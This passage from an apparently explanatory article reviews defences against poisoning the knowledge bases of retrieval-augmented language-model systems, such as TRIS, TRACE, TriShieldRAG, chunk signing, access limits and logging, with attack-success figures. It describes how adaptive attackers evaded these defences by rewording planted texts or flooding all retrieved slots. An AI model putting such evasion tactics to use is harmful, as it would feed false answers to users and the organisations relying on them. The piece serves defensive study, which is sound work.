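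- A language model answers the question from memory. It then removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show evidence of a genuine update. If it is unsure, it keeps the passage.

The default setting always runs the clustering and the repetition check, and uses the language model only when the two disagree. The test used GPT-3.5, with 50 retrieved passages and five planted ones per question.

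| Collection | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack with TRIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

Nearly all of this success comes from the repetition check, which alone cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. It detects PoisonedRAG's documents because they start with the question. ToxicRAG's documents don't repeat the question, so the check would probably miss them.

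Bin Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the design of TRIS but not its exact settings. This attacker reworded the question at the start of each planted text. The texts still ranked highly, and the repetition check removed almost none of them. The attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 45% without a defence. Running the language-model check on every question lowered the success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Attackers who also know the second embedding model or the exact thresholds remain untested.

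The language-model check also has limits. As intended, it removed nothing on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it would presumably remove nothing on questions about a company's private facts. ToxicRAG's fake updates could also exploit the check's exception for genuine ones.

TRIS fails when the system retrieves only five passages, and 85–93% of attacks succeed. Bin Munir and colleagues blame unreliable clustering, but a simpler explanation may be that five planted texts can fill all five places, and TRIS passes the original set to the model if it rejects every passage. Similarly, in Dahal and Xiong's test, a detector based on retrieval scores stopped 59 of 60 false answers when one of five passages was planted, but none when all five were.

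### Tracing the attacker's answer

An owner who learns of a wrong answer needs to find the text that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system for doing this. When a user reports a wrong answer through a feedback button, the system takes the question and the answer and searches the knowledge base for the texts responsible. It depends on someone noticing the error, and Bob might not have noticed.

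*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method called TRACE, which checks the retrieved passages before the model answers and tries to identify the answer an attacker wants.

TRACE measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's tendency to begin an answer:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

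Here x is the model's representation of the passage's tokens, y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and ∇ is the gradient (the response to a small change) with respect to token xᵢ. TRACE picks the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It looks for phrases that recur across passages, such as "400 euros", then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of y. If the same tokens remain influential in several passages, it raises an alarm. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so a company can't run it on a model it can only query.

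In tests with five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages, a balanced setting of TRACE detected 88% of attacks on average across three models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of attacks. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, 10,000 questions would produce about nine correct alarms and 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first check before closer investigation, not as an automatic block.

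TRACE flags agreement between passages as suspicious, while RobustRAG relies on it. When at least three honest passages supported the right answer, TRACE's false alarm rate rose to 39%, although this test had only 17 questions. With one planted passage among five, TRACE's balanced setting detected only 10% of attacks.

Chen and colleagues didn't test TRACE against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could plant a single persuasive text, or perhaps several that each word the false answer differently. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, found little cause for concern about this kind of testing in 51% of its 47 entries on poisoning, prompt injection and document origin. The rest have weaker evidence against an attacker who adapts.

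An owner can also trace a false answer by removing one passage at a time and asking the question again. If the false answer disappears, the removed passage was necessary for it. This works poorly when several planted passages support the same claim, because removing one leaves the others. Dahal and Xiong therefore also removed all the planted passages together and tested each one alone, which they could do only because they knew which passages were planted.

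### Controls on what enters the knowledge base

Defences that act after retrieval work poorly when planted texts make up most of the retrieved results. Controls on what enters the database can prevent that, but they have less experimental support.

**Automated screening.** *TriShieldRAG* checks each document on entry, gives more weight to trusted sources during retrieval, and has three models vote on the answer. These measures cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1% when the attacker didn't know about them. An attacker who did know changed the format of the poisoned documents, leaving out the repeated question and giving each one a plausible title. All 500 test documents then passed the entry check, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence.

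Restricting who can add or edit documents stops everyone else from planting poisoned ones. For example, a company could answer questions about travel costs only from a folder that two people in the finance department can edit. The benefit is clear without an experiment, but the studies above don't measure how much useful material such a restriction would exclude. It also can't protect an assistant meant to search everybody's messages.

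A publisher can sign a document with a secret key, and software can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If the owner signs each chunk and checks the signature at retrieval, an intruder who rewrites text in an open database can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. But a signature doesn't show that a document is true, so Eve could have signed her false sales report. Signing chunks is a recommendation, and its effect on poisoning hasn't been measured.

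A reliable record of the source could also improve the vote. *ReliabilityRAG* favors more reliable documents and still offers provable guarantees under certain assumptions. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rankings or timestamps because attackers can manipulate them, but a verified signature from the finance department would be harder to fake.

A human reviewer who knows the subject could reject a false hotel limit that an automated screen accepts. They would need to check the document against an authoritative source, because ToxicRAG's invented archives and corrections look plausible on their own. OWASP also recommends regular checks of the knowledge base, but gives no figures for how many planted documents these checks catch.

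A log should record who added each chunk, when, and which answers used it, as OWASP also recommends. The owner can then find other documents from the same account and other users who received the false answer, though logs don't stop an attack. This too is advice, although tracing experiments depend on such records.

**Removal.** The owner has to delete the planted file, its chunks and any copies in caches or backups that the system might restore. In the ConfusedPilot tests, Copilot stopped using deleted files within three minutes. The tests don't cover copies, such as false figures that Bob has saved in his own report, which the owner would have to find separately.
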